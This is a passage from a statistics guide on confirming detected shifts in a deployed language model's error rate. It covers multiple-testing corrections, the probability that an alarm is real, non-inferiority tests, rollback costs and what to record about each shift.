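Holm's method confirms two alarms and Benjamini-Hochberg four.

The team can set m to ten, ignoring the 20 monitors that raised no alarm, only because the p-values are selective. Benjamini-Hochberg requires that a p-value be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 when nothing has changed. Among the logs that raised the alarm, selective p-values meet this requirement and naive ones don't. If every detector has a cut-off of 2.09 standard errors, every alarm has a naive p-value below 0.036, so Benjamini-Hochberg would confirm all ten even if nothing had changed.

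Carrington and Fearnhead tried both methods in their simulations of redrawn scatter. In series with no true changes, each method gave at least one false positive 3% of the time. In series with nine true changes, switching from Holm's method to Benjamini-Hochberg raised the average number confirmed from 7.2 to 7.8, and the false discovery rate was about 0.5%. This rate was low partly because the detector had a high threshold and reported few false changes. In series with four changes, lowering the threshold raised the rate to nearly 3%, still within the 5% limit.

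Benjamini-Hochberg assumes independent p-values, but conditioning on the detector's output can make them dependent even when their windows don't overlap. Carrington and Fearnhead found correlations below 0.07 between the p-values at three well-separated dates, which is small enough to ignore. However, those dates were all in one series with independent noise, whereas accuracy and relevance scores usually come from the same responses, so one batch that is bad by chance can raise an alarm on both.

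The selective p-value for accuracy conditions only on the accuracy alarm. If relevance also raised an alarm, the noise in the shared responses was probably unusual, and the p-value for accuracy will tend to be too small. Holm's method allows any dependence between valid p-values, but it doesn't correct for p-values that are invalid in this way. Testing all the alarms on a second sample of requests gives valid p-values, because no alarm influenced that sample. The team can then use Holm's method, or a stricter version of Benjamini-Hochberg that divides the 5% by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of alarms. For ten alarms the divisor is 2.9, and this version would confirm two of the alarms above.

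Duplicate alarms also loosen the limit for all the others. In a review of five doubtful alarms, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.01 if the other four are large. If the same review includes 15 more alarms from a single obvious outage, the limit for that p-value rises to 16 × 0.05/20 = 0.04. The team should therefore treat alarms with one evident cause as one incident and choose in advance which metric will represent it.

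### How likely the alarm is to be real

A p-value of 0.03 doesn't mean a 3% chance that the alarm is false. Suppose that 20% of the alarms a team tests are real, and that its selective test has a level of 5% and a power of 60%. Of 100 alarms, 20 are real, and the test confirms 12 of them. The other 80 are false, and the test confirms 4 of them. So 4 of the 16 confirmed alarms, or 25%, are false.

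A confirmation multiplies the odds that an alarm is real by the test's power divided by its significance level, here 0.60/0.05, or 12. A failure to confirm multiplies them by 0.40/0.95, or 0.42. The final odds depend heavily on the team's odds before the test.

| Real alarms among those tested | Real among confirmed | Real among unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39% | 2% |
| 20% | 75% | 10% |
| 50% | 92% | 30% |
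| 80% | 98% | 63% |

The size of the p-value matters, as well as whether it is below 0.05. In the strong case, the likelihood ratio is still about 110 after conditioning, which turns starting odds of one to four into a probability above 95%. In the weak case, the ratio is at most about two for any true rise, so the same starting odds give a probability of at most one in three.

The starting share should come from past alarms that the team later settled another way, such as by finding the bug or grading a large second sample. If the share counts only the alarms that passed the same test, it will carry the test's mistakes into the next calculation. A new team has no such record and can only try several values, as in the table.

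A release on the same day can greatly raise the starting 20% probability that an alarm is real. With six releases in 200 days, a false alarm has a 3% chance of landing on a release day. If half of the team's real shifts have been dated to a release day, a real shift is 0.50/0.03, or about 17, times as likely as a false alarm to have such a date. The odds that the alarm is real then rise from 1:4 to about 4:1, a probability of 81%. For an alarm on any other day, the probability falls from 20% to 11%.

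The effect is weaker if the team also counts the three days after each release, because the range then covers 12% of the log. If 70% of real shifts fall in that range, the ratio is about 6 and the probability is 59%. If a product ships something every day, the coincidence is no evidence that the shift is real. The kind of release also matters, since a new model is more likely to change the error rate than a new button. The team should fix the range of days and these shares before the alarm. Otherwise they can easily remember the releases that fit and forget the others.

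### Showing that a rise is small

An update may have made the model worse even if the test fails to confirm the alarm, though teams often report that it had no effect. In the weak case, for example, the selective interval reaches 2.1 points, which would be a serious regression.

To conclude that nothing important changed, the team has to test that claim directly. It first states a margin, the smallest rise that would matter, for example one point. The null hypothesis of an equivalence test is that the true shift is at least as large as the margin, so a small p-value is evidence that any change is smaller. For error rates the team usually needs only the upper side, which clinical researchers call a non-inferiority test. It rejects at the 5% level if

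observed rise + 1.645 × standard error < margin.

A large fall in refusals may be as worrying as a large rise, so the team runs a second test against the lower margin and requires both tests to reject.

Suppose a second sample shows a rise of 0.3 points. Its meaning depends on how many responses the team graded in each window.

| Audits in each window | Significantly above zero? | Upper limit | Below a margin of one point? |
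|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | No | 1.9 points | No |
| 8,000 | No | 0.9 points | Yes |
| 40,000 | Borderline (z = 1.9) | 0.6 points | Yes |

The ordinary test's result is nearly the same in each row, but the first sample is consistent with a rise of almost two points, while the others rule out a rise of one point. If the last sample had shown a slightly larger rise, both tests would have been significant, and the team could have concluded that the error rate had risen, but by too little to justify a rollback.

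Showing equivalence requires large samples. If the error rate hasn't changed, 4,000 audits in each window give about a 66% chance of ruling out a rise of one percentage point, and 8,000 give about 90%. Halving the margin requires four times as many audits for the same chance. The team should set the margin before it sees the results, based on the harm a rise would do, because almost any result is "equivalent" under a wide enough margin.

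### Rolling back before the test is finished

A test at the 5% level treats a false confirmation as the mistake to avoid. When the errors are dangerous, leaving a bad update in place may be far worse. Let q be the probability that the update did harm, H the cost of keeping a harmful update until the test is finished, and C the cost of withdrawing a harmless one. Rolling back at once has the lower expected cost if qH is greater than (1 − q)C, which means

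q > C / (C + H).

If the wrong answers could lead someone to take a dangerous dose of a medicine, H might be 100 times C, and the team should act even if the probability that the shift is real is only 1%. Almost any alarm meets that threshold, including one with a selective p-value of 0.34. C can also be close to zero, as it was when Anthropic withdrew its instruction to keep answers short.

For ordinary errors, the decision can depend on the corrected size of the rise. Suppose the test will take a week, and the team considers a needless rollback as bad as 2,100 wrong answers. At 100,000 requests a day, a true rise of 1.2 points would cause 8,400 extra wrong answers in that week, so the team should roll back if q is above 20%. In the weak case, with starting odds of one to four, q is about 25% for a rise of that size, so the team would roll back. But if the true rise is 0.5 points, the week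 would bring only 3,500 extra wrong answers, and the threshold is 37.5%. q is then about 33%, so the team should wait, and relying on the raw estimate of 1.22 points would have led it to roll back wrongly.

Rolling back too readily can do harm. If 20% of alarms are real and the team reverses an update after every alarm, four in five rollbacks remove a harmless update. The removed version may have fixed security holes or made fewer mistakes on tasks that the monitor doesn't cover, and a hurried rollback can introduce new faults. Engineers who have seen several good releases withdrawn because of false alarms may start to ignore the alarms.

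A partial rollback lowers H and still lets the team compare the two versions. If the errors are dangerous, even a small share of traffic on the new version may be too much. The team can then withdraw the update completely and finish the test on stored requests. It should decide in advance which kinds of error justify an immediate rollback, because any alarm can seem urgent under pressure.

### What to write down about a detected shift

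Someone who reads the team's account months later should be able to check how the team reached its decision. The table lists what the account should contain, with the strong case as an example and invented details where needed.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Metric, users and windows | Error rate, all users, ten days on each side of 4 June |
| Raw counts | 200 errors in 4,000 audits before, 278 in 4,000 after |
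| How the team found the date | One-step binary segmentation of a 200-day log, with no manual changes |
| Standard error and its basis | 0.487 points; no clustering by user and no correlation between days in a quiet period |
| Test and guarantee | Selective test, conditional on the date, p = 0.0017 |
| Size of the shift | 1.9 points, 95% interval 0.8 to 2.9, corrected for detection |
| Other alarms | One of ten in the half-year; passes Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% |
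| Starting probability | 20% of past alarms were real; no release on 4 June, one on 1 June |
| Traffic and grader | Same mix of requests; both windows regraded with one frozen grader |
| Margin | A rise of one point would justify a rollback |
| Decision | Update withdrawn for 95% of users; the team will restore it if a comparison on live traffic rules out a rise of one point |

If the team also reports the naive p-value or the raw rise, it should label each as uncorrected, since readers tend to remember the more dramatic number. It should keep the same record for alarms that it failed to confirm or never tested. Without those records, it can't estimate what share of its alarms are real, and it will have to guess the starting probability that the next one is.
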